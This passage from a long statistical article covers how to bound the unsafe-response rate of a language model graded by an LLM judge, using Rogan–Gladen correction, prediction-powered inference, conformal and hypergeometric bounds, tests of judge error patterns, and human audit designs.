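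Together with the condition from Lee and colleagues, this implies that if the judge's errors are at least as common as unsafe responses, the Rogan–Gladen correction cannot improve on human labels alone in a large random audit, however many responses the judge grades.

High agreement guarantees neither a high J nor any saving in human labels. Dorner and colleagues prove that at every agreement rate from 50% up to but not including 100%, a judge can have exactly the right flag rate and still save no labels.

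They computed the largest possible saving for several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and for six models on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 replaced expert judgements of chatbot answers. It was below the limit of two except when the best models of the time judged Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, on MMLU. Many of the MMLU values were well below two. They note that earlier studies of PPI for model evaluation rarely found gains above 50% in effective sample size, and never above 100%.

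If judges keep improving, as they have since 2024, PPI could save more human labels on any fixed task. When the judge makes only a fraction ε as many errors as the model makes failures, the limit on PPI's reduction in human labels rises from a factor of 2 to 2/ε. In the running example, a tenfold reduction would be possible only if the judge made at most 12 errors in 2,000 responses. But developers are also trying to lower the model's unsafe rate, and the limit rises only if the judge's error rate falls proportionally faster. If the unsafe rate fell to 0.3%, the same tenfold reduction would require a judge that was wrong at most 0.06% of the time.

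How much human labelling a judge saves also depends on the task, as the AlpacaEval result shows. Dorner and colleagues accept that a judge can save more when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialised judge. Some safety questions fit this description. For example, recognising a working recipe for a nerve agent is probably easier than resisting every attempt to extract one. Borderline medical or self-harm advice is less promising, because the judge has to make the same fine distinctions as the model.

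Graded scores can also raise the limit on how much human labeling a judge saves. When Dorner and colleagues replaced Llama 3.1 405B's yes-or-no verdicts with its probabilities, the savings on MMLU increased for every model, but they stayed below a factor of two for models about as capable as the judge or more capable.

Choosing which responses humans label may be the most useful way around the limit. The theorem assumes that every response is equally likely to be audited, but unsafe responses are concentrated among the flagged ones. With the same 400 labels, humans could check all 112 flagged responses and a random 288 of the 1,888 that the judge passed. The evaluator then weights each group by its size. By the usual formula for stratified samples, the margin falls to about 0.9 points, compared with 1.35 for tuned PPI and 1.67 for human labels alone. Matching that margin with randomly chosen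 human labels alone would take about 1,270 of them, well over double the 400 used here.

This design is weakest at accounting for the six unsafe responses that the judge passed. A sample of 288 misses all six about 37% of the time, and the formula would then give an unsafe rate of zero for the passed responses. The evaluator should use an exact upper bound for that group instead, since about 1% of the passed responses could still be unsafe even if none of the 288 sampled are.

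## What the bound covers: one response, the next batch or the underlying rate

If humans label all 2,000 responses in the running example and call 60 unsafe, the unsafe rate of that batch is exactly 3%, with no need for an interval. But the evaluator drew the batch from a larger population of possible prompts and answers, and the unsafe rate of that population is still uncertain. The standard formula gives an estimate of 3.0% ± 0.75 points.

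The confidence intervals for the corrected rate and for the human audit estimate the unsafe rate in the population, while a conformal set covers the label of one response. A third quantity is the unsafe share of a particular batch, such as the 2,000 responses already graded or the next 2,000 that users receive. A bound on one of these quantities can be useless for another.

### Fixed prompts and the population behind them

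In February 2026, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) formalised part of this distinction in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. They separate benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

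Benchmark accuracy is not quite the share of correct answers in one run, because a model may answer the same question differently the next time. The safety equivalent is the unsafe rate over many repeated answers to the same 2,000 prompts. Suppose that 5% of prompts draw an unsafe answer 60% of the time and the others never do, so the unsafe rate is 3%. If humans label every response, the 95% margins are:

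| Quantity | One answer per prompt | Ten answers per prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe share of the labelled responses | 0 | 0 |
| Unsafe rate on these 2,000 prompts | ±0.48 points | ±0.15 points |
| Unsafe rate on all similar prompts | ±0.75 points | ±0.59 points |

Sampling ten answers per prompt cuts the margin for the fixed prompts to about a third. It reduces the margin for the population of prompts much less, because the sample still contains only 2,000 prompts.

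With one answer per prompt, the evaluator can't separate variation between prompts from variation between answers to the same prompt, and so has to use ±0.75 points for both rates. NIST's *New Report*, a summary on the institute's website, describes the same problem, in which the usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but makes intervals for benchmark accuracy too wide. The summary notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether a developer may claim an improvement can depend on the choice of target.

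Most readers of a system card probably care about the underlying rate in the population of prompts, since they want to know how the model will behave on prompts the developer did not write. That rate has a clear meaning only if the evaluator had some procedure for drawing prompts.

For a batch that the judge has already graded, the difference between batch and population is usually small. Tasche (2019), in *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift*, simulated samples of 50 cases and checked whether confidence intervals for the population's share also contained the sample's share. The intervals from all but two of the ten or so methods contained it often enough, and Tasche concluded that separate prediction intervals seem unnecessary. This is probably because the estimate is computed from the same sample, so it rises when the sample happens to contain more positive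 cases.

In the running example, the Rogan–Gladen margin is 2.5 points for the population and 2.3 points for the unsafe share of the 2,000 graded responses. The margins are close because most of the uncertainty comes from the audit of the judge. This reasoning does not extend to a future batch, because its responses were not used in the estimate.

### From conformal sets to a count

The range that conformal sets give for the unsafe rate also works for the count in a batch. Let *A* be the number of responses with the set {unsafe}, *B* the number with {safe, unsafe}, and *e* the number of sets that miss the true label. An unsafe response without "unsafe" in its set is a miss, and so is a safe response with the set {unsafe}, so the unsafe count *U* satisfies

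*A* − *e* ≤ *U* ≤ *A* + *B* + *e*.

This is true of any batch, but the evaluator doesn't know *e*. Marginal coverage of 90% only limits the average of *e* to 200 in 2,000 responses. If the sets repeat the invented judge's verdicts, then *A* = 112 and *B* = 0, and using *e* = 200 gives a range for *U* of 0 to 312, or 0% to 15.6%.

Raising the target helps only up to 96.8%, the share of responses the judge labels correctly. With a large calibration set, the judge's verdicts alone can meet any target up to that level. At exactly 96.8%, *e* averages 64 and the range is 48 to 176, or 2.4% to 8.8%. At any higher target, every set must contain both labels, and the range is 0% to 100%. A classifier with graded scores would avoid this sudden jump, but a smaller *e* would still mean a larger *B*.

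Even the range from 2.4% to 8.8% is not a confidence interval, because *e* varies around its average. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that when the scores have no ties, the number of covered responses in a batch follows exactly a beta-binomial distribution with parameters *k* and *n* + 1 − *k*, where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *k* is the position of the threshold among their scores. For 400 calibration cases and a 90% target, the number of misses in a batch of 2,000 averages about 200 and lies between roughly 140 and 270 in 95% of repetitions. Most of that spread comes from the random draw of calibration cases, which affects the whole batch in the same direction, so grading more responses doesn't average it away.

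Label-conditional coverage gives a much better upper end. The only misses that can push *U* above *A* + *B* are unsafe responses whose sets leave out "unsafe". Marginal coverage allows these to be 10% of all 2,000 responses, while label-conditional coverage allows them to be only 10% of the unsafe ones. On average, then, *U* ≤ *A* + *B* + α*U*, which rearranges to

*U* ≤ (*A* + *B*)/(1 − α).

The invented judge has a sensitivity of 0.90, so its verdicts just meet a 90% target for unsafe responses. The upper end falls from 312 to 112/0.90, or about 124 (6.2%). The lower end depends on the error level the evaluator sets for safe responses. If that level is 3%, which the judge also just meets, the same reasoning gives *U* ≥ (112 − 0.03 × 2,000)/0.97, or about 54 (2.7%).

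The upper limit is the number of unsafe responses if the judge never flagged a safe one, and the lower limit is the number if it never missed an unsafe one. The Rogan–Gladen correction uses both error rates in one equation and gives an estimate of 60. The sets give only a range because coverage of "at least" 90% sets a maximum for each error rate but no minimum.

Like the marginal version, the label-conditional bound holds only on average. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026), which applies label-conditional sets to checks on face photographs, cautions that an individual test set can fall short of the stated coverage. The shortfall can be large when unsafe calibration cases are scarce. With 12 such cases and a 90% target, the threshold is the highest of the 12 scores. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives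 a beta distribution for coverage, under which this threshold would cover 92% of unsafe responses on average, but less than 78% of them in one audit out of 20.

### Batch predictive inference

An evaluator can also bound the batch directly, without constructing sets for single responses. *Batch Predictive Inference* (Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban, 2025) shows how to use *n* labelled cases to construct a range for a function of *m* unlabelled ones, such as their mean or median. If all *n* + *m* cases are exchangeable, the range contains the true value for the batch with probability at least 1 − α. When unsafe responses are labelled 1 and safe ones 0, the mean is the share of the batch that is unsafe.

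The method extends the ranking argument behind ordinary conformal prediction. Each case in the batch has a rank from 1 to *n* + 1 among the calibration scores, and exchangeability makes every sorted list of the batch's *m* ranks equally likely. For three calibration cases and a batch of two, there are ten such lists. The evaluator fixes an ordering of the lists in advance, discards the most extreme ones, up to a share α, and finds the lowest and highest values the function can take under the remaining lists.

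Simpler extensions of conformal prediction need far more labels. One splits the calibration data into groups as large as the batch and treats each group as a single case. For a batch of 2,000 and a 95% guarantee, this would require at least 38,000 human labels.

For the mean, Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban suggest ordering the lists by the sum of their ranks, and they give an algorithm that makes this feasible. This ordering works badly for yes-or-no labels. By direct calculation, an audit with 12 unsafe responses in 400 would give a range of 0% to about 55% for the next 2,000. Ranks 1 and 388 add very different amounts to the sum, although both correspond to a safe response with a score of 0. A batch in which half the responses are unsafe can therefore have an ordinary sum of ranks if the other half rank near the bottom. They warn that the range is short only if the ordering of the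 lists resembles the ordering of the values, and they also offer the option of taking the ordering from a separate split of the data.

With two labels there is an easier way to use exchangeability. Put the 400 audited responses and the next 2,000 into one pool, and let *T* be the number of unsafe responses among all 2,400. The audited responses are then a random 400 from the pool. The number of unsafe ones among them follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement:

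P(12 unsafe in the audit) = C(*T*, 12) × C(2,400 − *T*, 388) ÷ C(2,400, 400),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The evaluator keeps every *T* for which a count as low as 12 and a count as high as 12 each have a probability above 2.5%. This leaves values from 40 to 120. Subtracting the 12 already found gives 28 to 108 unsafe responses in the next 2,000, or 1.4% to 5.4%. A normal approximation gives 1.2% to 4.8%, which is too low at both ends.

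The same audit gave an exact interval of 1.6% to 5.2% for the population. The range for the batch is slightly wider because it also accounts for chance variation in the batch, which matters more when the batch is small. For the next 100 responses, the same calculation gives a range of 0 to 8 unsafe responses.

Lee, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Dobriban also describe a quicker bound for very large samples, based on a concentration inequality (a general limit on how far an average can differ from its expected value). Here it gives a range of 0% to 10.4%, so the hypergeometric calculation is worth the small extra effort.

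All these ranges assume that the calibration labels are correct. With judge labels, they would bound the number of flags instead.

### What conformal methods for LLM judges bound

Most conformal work on LLM judges is about single ratings. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts an interval around the rating that humans would give one text, using half of each dataset for calibration and half for testing. When GPT-4o mini judged the coherence of news summaries on a scale from 1 to 5, one method's intervals contained the average human rating 93% of the time, but they were 2.87 points wide on average, on a scale that spans 4 points.

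Intervals like these can show which verdicts to distrust, and *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) uses the width of its sets for this purpose. They can't easily give a precise average. Averaging the lower and upper ends over 2,000 summaries would give a range for the mean rating that is still about 2.87 points wide, before allowing for the intervals that miss. *Robust Conformal Consensus* (2026) combines several judges, but its intervals are also for ratings. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) produces a shortlist of answers to one query that should contain the answer humans prefer.

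Other methods let the judge abstain and limit the error rate among the verdicts it gives. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) does this for judges that choose the better of two answers. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and the method averages the two results to get an uncertainty score. It then accepts verdicts whose uncertainty is below a threshold. This threshold is set on human-labelled cases, as the highest one at which the accepted verdicts include at most αn − 1 errors, where n is the number of accepted verdicts. With α = 0.10, a thousand accepted verdicts can include at most 99 errors.

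In the experiments, the average error rate among accepted verdicts was 9.7% to 9.9% when the limit was set at 10%. On RewardBench, a set of human preference judgements, a judge with 14 billion parameters kept 89% of its verdicts.

A limit of 10% or 5% is too loose for an unsafe rate of 3%. This follows from the inequality for sets, with abstentions as *B* and accepted errors as *e*. The invented judge is wrong on 3.2% of responses, so a 5% limit would let it keep all 2,000 verdicts. That limit allows 100 errors, so the unsafe count could be anywhere from 12 to 212.

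The method becomes more useful if humans label the abstentions. Suppose a judge with graded scores could accept 1,700 of the 2,000 verdicts at a 1% error limit. Once humans had labelled the other 300, the only remaining uncertainty would come from errors among the accepted verdicts, which would average at most 17, or 0.85 percentage points. That is about as precise as the stratified audit of 400 responses, although the method would also need calibration labels on top of these 300.

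*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) replaces the average guarantee with one that holds with high probability over the calibration data, which is closer to what a reported bound needs. Its judge checks factual answers, and when it is uncertain it searches the web and tries again. The proof covers thresholds fixed in advance, but the standard version of the method tries many pairs of thresholds on the calibration data. The paper reports a more conservative variant that corrects for this. In one of the three ways of scoring the experiments, the "true" labels come from another language model, whose errors could affect the measured error rate.

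The "reliability level" in Mouzouni (2026), *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration*, looks more like a pass rate. The evaluator asks a system each of *n* questions several times, and a human checks the most frequent answer to each. The reliability level is the number of these answers that are correct, divided by *n* + 1. GPT-4.1 gets 94.6% on a set of school mathematics problems.

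Mouzouni describes this level as a lower bound on how often the most frequent answer will be right in later use. That is true only on average over calibration sets, because the same data determine the level. For a system that is right 97% of the time, a check of 400 questions would give a level above 97% in about 46% of repetitions. Dividing by *n* + 1 makes the estimate very slightly cautious but doesn't produce a confidence bound. Checking only the most frequent answer would also hide many safety failures, because a prompt that draws an unsafe answer three times in ten would count as a success.

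*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) covers repeated responses to the same prompt. For each prompt, it gives a lower bound on the number of responses up to and including the first unsafe one. With 90% coverage, the bound holds for at least 90% of prompts, apart from a small allowance for sampling error. The other 10% could produce an unsafe response on the first attempt, so the guarantee can't show that the unsafe rate for single responses is below 10%.

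Their guarantee also defines "unsafe" by the label of an automated audit function, which acts as the judge. If that function wrongly flagged 3% of safe responses at random, even a model that was never unsafe would be flagged at least once in its first four attempts about 11% of the time. On identical prompts, no valid 90% bound could then exceed four attempts.

*CORA* (2026) comes nearest to bounding a rate of harm. It lets an AI agent operating a phone act without confirmation only when an estimated risk score is below a threshold. The threshold keeps the expected share of actions that are both executed and harmful below a chosen limit. This limits future harm by restricting the agent, whereas a safety evaluation estimates the harm from a system as it is. The formula treats the harm labels as correct.

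*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) addresses disagreement between machine and human scores. It calibrates a limit on toxicity using outputs that have both scores, and it targets the most toxic outputs rather than the share of unsafe ones. The experiments use one classifier in place of the human annotator and a second, deliberately biased classifier as the machine scorer, so they do not test the errors of a real LLM judge.

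### Allowing for judge errors in a bound on the batch

No published conformal method appears to both bound an unsafe rate and correct for the judge's errors. The certification test by Feng and colleagues targets the unsafe rate and corrects for those errors, but it is an ordinary hypothesis test with a normal approximation.

An evaluator with a random audit can build such a bound for a batch by applying the hypergeometric argument separately to flagged and passed responses. This requires the same conditions as prediction-powered inference. In the audit of 400, humans called 11 of the 23 flagged responses and 1 of the 377 passed responses unsafe. Using a 97.5% confidence range for each group, the combined range is roughly 25 to 120 unsafe responses among the 2,000 graded, or 1.2% to 6%.

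That is wider than the 1.4% to 5.4% from the human labels alone. Splitting the audit makes each range less certain, and adding the two worst cases is conservative. Approximate methods that combine the same data, such as tuned prediction-powered inference, do use the judge to narrow the range, but they rely on large samples.

The exact bound is much tighter with the stratified audit, in which humans check all 112 flagged responses and 288 of the passed ones. They find all 54 unsafe responses among the flagged ones, so the only uncertainty is how many passed responses are unsafe. If one of the 288 is unsafe, the hypergeometric bounds are 1 to 33 unsafe responses among all the passed ones, so the batch contains 55 to 87, or 2.8% to 4.4%. This range has at least 95% coverage at these sample sizes, whatever kind of mistakes the judge makes. It applies only to the 2,000 graded responses. A claim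 about the population must also include the sampling error of about 0.75 points from drawing those 2,000.

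## Whether judge errors are random given the true label

The stratified audit gives a valid range whatever mistakes the judge makes. The corrected conformal threshold lacks this guarantee because it assumes class-conditional noise, meaning that the judge's errors are random given the true label. That assumption is almost always false for an LLM judge, though how much this affects the results depends on the method.

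### Three kinds of error

If the judge grades a response many times with the same settings, the response's flag propensity is the share of runs in which the judge flags it. The false-flag rate is the average flag propensity of the safe responses, and the sensitivity is the average flag propensity of the unsafe ones. Errors can arise in three ways.

With run-to-run variation, the judge gives different verdicts on the same response. A safe response with a 0.3 propensity to be flagged gets a false flag in about three runs out of ten.

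Under class-conditional noise, the chance of a judge error depends only on the response's true label. The invented judge would have a 3% chance of flagging any safe response and a 10% chance of missing any unsafe one. Whether the judge errs may be determined at random each time it grades a response, or only once per response, so that it repeats any mistake in every run.

Content-dependent errors occur mostly in recognisable kinds of response, such as safe answers that discuss drugs in detail. The false-flag rate could still average 3% while being 13% for those answers and close to zero for the rest.

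Grading each response several times and taking a majority vote removes only the run-to-run variation. If the invented judge made its errors independently in each run, two runs would disagree on 2 × 0.03 × 0.97, or 5.8%, of safe responses and 18% of unsafe ones, about 124 of the 2,000 in total. A vote over enough runs would then label every response correctly. But the vote would contain the same 64 errors as a single run if the judge always repeated its verdicts. Voting can also make some errors more likely. If a single run has a 0.6 probability of flagging a particular safe response, a vote over many runs would almost always flag it.

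### What happens when judges grade the same response again

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 judges which response was safer in each of 2,303 pairs. It ran the judges at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness from a model's output. In a second run, between 0% and 5.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge, and the overall win rates moved by less than one point.

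Yet the same judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on only 62% to 71% of pairs. If each judge's disagreements had been random, occurring independently on each run and with the same probability on every pair, two runs would have differed on more than 40% of pairs. Most of the disagreement with humans therefore persisted across runs, so rerunning the judges could not have removed it.

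Those judges are now old, but newer ones are not always more repeatable. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) reran GPT-4.1 as a judge at temperature zero on 500 coding and mathematics prompts, with both models' answers held fixed. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between win, tie and loss. When the judge gave only a verdict, without reasoning first, 2% to 7% changed. Most changes were near ties, so a yes-or-no safety judge with mostly clear cases would probably change fewer verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) found that two small OpenAI models at temperature 1 departed from their own majority verdict in 13.6% of trials, although the order of the answers also varied between trials.

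*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle images, reports almost identical average scores when its judge graded the same outputs three times. The individual verdicts may still have varied, since Yorke's results show that an average can stay still while many verdicts change in both directions. Such changes hardly matter for a reported rate, but they matter a great deal if the verdicts decide which responses a human reviews.

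Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how much repetition is worth. Seven open-weight models judged whether 250 answers to reasoning problems matched a reference answer, ten times each under three different prompts. If ρ is the correlation between two verdicts on the same item, given its true label, then *N* runs are worth

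*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent verdicts. On the items where half the answers were correct, ρ was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten runs were worth between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Even unlimited runs would be worth at most 1/ρ, or two. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, reached the same conclusion with essay grading, where repeated calls made the scores stable but not accurate: "replication sharpens a biased number".

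Evaluators may also be tempted to use reruns in place of a human audit. A latent class model treats the true labels as unknown and estimates the judge's error rates from how often its repeated verdicts disagree. The standard version assumes that the verdicts are independent given the true label, so a judge that consistently repeats the same errors appears accurate. When Zhang and Martinez fitted this version in 42 settings, it underestimated the total error rate in every one, and its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate never contained the value from human labels. Adding a parameter for the correlation between verdicts raised coverage to 90% on the balanced items, but this approach still depends on the model being correct.

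Using several different judges has limited benefit because they tend to fail on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Kohli's simulation accounted for each judge's error rates and for how much humans disagreed about each question, so shared difficulty explains only part of the overlap. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, found a similar pattern with safety judges, whose accuracy fell considerably on responses that all the other judges had got wrong. Errors shared by many models are hard to explain as random, so something in the responses must be causing them.

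### What the conformal corrections assume

Sesia and colleagues state their assumption as

judge's label ⊥ response | true label,

which means that once the true label is known, the response gives no further information about the judge's verdict. Penso and colleagues make the same assumption in their general noise model.

The assumption that judge errors are random given the true label means that the verdict doesn't depend on the response once the label is known. A deterministic judge always gives the same verdict on the same response, so it satisfies the assumption only if it gives one verdict to all safe responses and one verdict, possibly different, to all unsafe ones. Such a judge is always right, always wrong, or gives every response the same label. A deterministic judge that is useful but imperfect therefore violates the assumption.

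The proofs require only a weaker condition, because they use the response only through the classifier's score. Among safe responses, those the judge flags must have the same distribution of scores as those it passes, and likewise among unsafe responses. A deterministic judge can meet this condition if its errors are unrelated to the score. That would be easy with a useless score, such as a random number, but it is much harder with a good classifier, which has probably learned from similar text and rates many of the same answers as unsafe.

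Suppose the 1,940 safe responses in the running example are of two types, plain answers and detailed answers on sensitive subjects, and the classifier is more likely to label the detailed ones unsafe.

| Safe responses | Number | False flags | False-flag rate | "Unsafe" in conformal set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 1,552 | 8 | 0.5% | 0% |
| Detailed | 388 | 50 | 13% | 26.5% |
| All | 1,940 | 58 | 3% | 5.3% |

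At the threshold in the earlier example, 53 of the 112 flagged responses and 94 of the 1,888 passed ones had "unsafe" in their sets. From these counts, the correction estimated that the sets covered 93% of unsafe responses. The correction treats the false flags as typical safe responses, so it attributes about 3 of the 53 to false flags and the other 50 to unsafe responses.

But most false flags in the table are detailed answers, and about 13 of them have "unsafe" in their sets. That leaves only 40 of the 54 truly unsafe responses that the judge caught with "unsafe" in their sets, so the true coverage is 74%. An evaluator aiming for 90% would accept this threshold if the sample were large enough to make the safety margin small. The judge's labels and the scores are the same in both cases, so running the judge on more responses would not reveal the problem.

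The correction can also underestimate coverage, which makes the sets larger than they need to be. This happens if the classifier recognises as safe exactly those answers that the judge wrongly flags.

### Why the Rogan–Gladen correction needs less

The flag-rate equation follows from counting alone. With 58 false flags among 1,940 safe responses, the false-flag rate is 3% however the false flags are spread. The correction that Lee and colleagues use therefore needs only the average sensitivity and the average false-flag rate, provided both are the same in the audit and the evaluation.

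If the audit is a random sample from the evaluation, this holds apart from sampling error, because detailed answers make up about 20% of the safe responses in both. The variance formula also still holds, because each safe response in the audit is an independent draw with a 3% chance of being one the judge flags. The number of false flags therefore has the same binomial distribution as it would if the judge flagged each safe response at random with probability 3%.

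An audit with a different mix of responses can give the wrong correction. If detailed answers made up 40% of its safe responses, the audit would find a false-flag rate of 5.5% on average, and the corrected unsafe rate would be about 0.1% instead of 3%, even though the judge's error rate on each type of response was the same. New attacks and new models can change both the mix and the error rates within each type.

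### Error rates on human-labelled safety data

The average error rates of real judges vary widely. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 completions from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, taking the majority label of three human annotators as the truth. One judge was a classifier trained for this benchmark, and the others were general models with a short grading prompt. Precision is the share of flagged completions that humans also called harmful, and recall is another name for sensitivity. The published figures imply that about 270 of the completions (45%) were harmful, and the last two columns are calculated using this count.

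| Judge | Precision | Recall | False-flag rate | Flag rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 0.6% | 3% |

The reported attack success rate for the same completions would range from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. Even a judge with high precision can greatly underestimate the rate. Qwen2.5-3B was right about 16 of the 18 completions it flagged but missed the other 254 harmful ones.

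Gao suggests multiplying the classifier's flag rate by its precision. On these data that gives 44%, close to the true rate. But precision depends on the unsafe rate as well as on the classifier's error rates. With the same error rates and an unsafe rate of 3%, the classifier would flag about 18% of responses, and only about 16% of those flags would be correct. Multiplying by the benchmark's precision of 0.835 would give 15%, five times the true rate. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this error because it uses the false-flag rate instead of precision.

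The three general models were small, and Gao did not tune their prompts, so their low recall is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. But newer judges still differ widely. *AICompanionBench* (2026) reports false-flag rates from 3% to 90% on harmless conversations with AI companions across 20 model configurations, including 9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 26% for GPT-5.4.

### Errors linked to topic, style and length

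Average rates cannot show whether errors are random within each class. For that, someone has to look at which responses the judge gets wrong.

*From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (Hu, Wei and Atluri, 2026) tested a GPT-5-based grader at Microsoft on 1,250 responses that humans had labelled for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. The grader gave a separate verdict for each category. Its errors imply a false-flag rate of about 9.7% for violence and 3.5% for self-harm, a gap far too large to be chance with around 1,200 safe labels in each category. Two language models then sorted the 329 errors by cause, and a third settled disagreements. Educational or explanatory framing accounted for 47% of the errors, and alarming vocabulary for another 43%. Both are features of the text, so a conformal classifier could easily react to them too.

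A smaller check found a similar pattern. For *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, annotators labelled 500 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge had 43 false flags and 3 misses, and the paper attributes the false flags to surface cues about the topic. It concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds. That is reasonable for this sample, where false flags outnumbered misses 14 to 1 even though 37% of responses were unsafe, but it assumes the error rates hold across the experiments.

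In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, topic also affected how often the judges agreed with human annotators. Every judge agreed with the annotators on fewer than 60% of the self-harm pairs, while the best judge reached 78% on child sexual abuse material. Some of this difference could come from disagreement among the annotators rather than mistakes by the judges.

The evidence on length is weaker. When Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model lengthen answers without changing their meaning, win rates moved by less than 2.5 points. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a much larger effect from padding on LLMBar, a general test of judges, with a bias rate of 0.55 for a very small model and about 0.13 for the strongest models. Length may affect judgments of whether an answer is harmful less than judgments of which answer is better. Evaluators should still check for a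 length effect, since longer answers usually contain more detail.

Both Gao and *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) also find that presentation alone can mislead safety judges.

### Testing whether error rates differ

An audit can test whether the judge's errors depend on content. The evaluator divides the audited responses into strata, for example by topic, length or language, and, among the responses that humans called safe, compares the judge's false-flag rate across strata. The same comparison among unsafe responses tests whether the judge's sensitivity varies. Under class-conditional noise, these rates differ across strata only by chance. Fisher's exact test, which works with small counts, gives the probability under that assumption of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. The evaluator should choose the strata before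 looking at the errors, because among twenty arbitrary splits one will probably look significant.

For two strata of equal size with false-flag rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level takes about

7.85 × [*f*₁(1 − *f*₁) + *f*₂(1 − *f*₂)] ÷ (*f*₁ − *f*₂)²

safe responses in each. The exact test needs 10% to 25% more.

| False-flag rates | Safe responses per stratum |
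| --- | --- |
| 0.5% and 13% | 60 |
| 2% and 7% | 270 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |

If the audit of 300 safe responses in the running example were random, it would contain about 60 detailed answers. By direct calculation, the exact test would then detect the difference between error rates of 0.5% for plain answers and 13% for detailed ones about 98% of the time. If the rates were 2% and 7%, which also average 3%, the test would miss the difference more than half the time. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that the errors are uniform, and an interval for the difference is more informative than the test alone.

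Differences in sensitivity are harder to detect. Telling a sensitivity of 95% from one of 80% takes about 73 unsafe responses per stratum, and at an unsafe rate of 3% an evaluator would have to label nearly 5,000 random responses to get them. Such differences hardly matter for the Rogan–Gladen correction, since sensitivity has little influence on it at low unsafe rates. But they matter a lot for a conformal guarantee about unsafe responses, because the responses the judge misses may be the ones the classifier also rates as safe.

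An evaluator who wants to use a corrected conformal threshold should stratify by the classifier's score, because the method requires judge errors to be unrelated to that score given the true label. In the two-type example, the judge flags 13% of the safe responses whose prediction sets include "unsafe" and 2.4% of the other safe responses. Detecting this difference takes about 100 safe responses from each group. Only one in twenty safe responses is in the first group, so the evaluator would have to sample that group deliberately.

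A regression is more practical than a series of tests when checking several features. *Skewed Score* (2025) provides a Bayesian version that can estimate how scores depend on length, the grader and the individual item. Its examples use simulated data, so they don't show how large these effects are in practice.

If the judge's error rates differ between strata, the evaluator can correct each stratum with its own rates and then weight the results by each stratum's share of the evaluation. Shen and colleagues offer an extension of this kind. However, every stratum needs its own audit, and a false-flag rate estimated from 60 responses is very uncertain.

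Conformal methods can relax the independence assumption in a similar way. *Robust Conformal Prediction Using Privileged Information* (2024) lets the chance of a corrupted label depend on an extra variable, which could be the topic for a safety judge, and requires independence only among cases with the same value of that variable. It also gives a lower bound on coverage when this independence holds only approximately. The bound depends on how far independence fails, which an evaluator can learn only from human labels.

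## Estimating judge error rates from human audits

An evaluator can learn the sensitivity and false-flag rate of a judge only by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. How the evaluator chooses the responses to label determines which of these rates the audit can measure, how many labels it needs, and whether the results need weighting.

### Three audit designs

In a random audit, the evaluator samples responses from the evaluation without looking at the judge's verdicts. In a verdict-based audit, the evaluator samples flagged and passed responses separately, usually checking a much larger share of the flagged ones. In a fixed-class audit, the evaluator collects fixed numbers of safe and unsafe responses, such as the 300 safe and 100 unsafe responses in the Rogan–Gladen example.

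| Design | Simple proportions estimate | Other quantities need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | Unsafe rate, sensitivity, false-flag rate, precision | Nothing |
| Verdict-based | Precision, unsafe share of passed responses | Weights from the number of flagged and passed responses |
| Fixed-class | Sensitivity, false-flag rate | The flag rate from the evaluation |

The stratified audit in the running example is verdict-based, since humans check all 112 flagged responses but only a random 288 of the 1,888 passed ones. It would typically find 54 unsafe responses among the flagged ones and one among the passed ones. Without weights, the sensitivity seems to be 54/55, or 98%, and the false-flag rate 58/345, or 17%. With these two numbers, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an unsafe rate of −14%.

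Each labelled pass stands for 1,888/288, or 6.56, responses. With this weight,

sensitivity = 54/(54 + 1 × 6.56) = 89%,

false-flag rate = 58/(58 + 287 × 6.56) = 3.0%.

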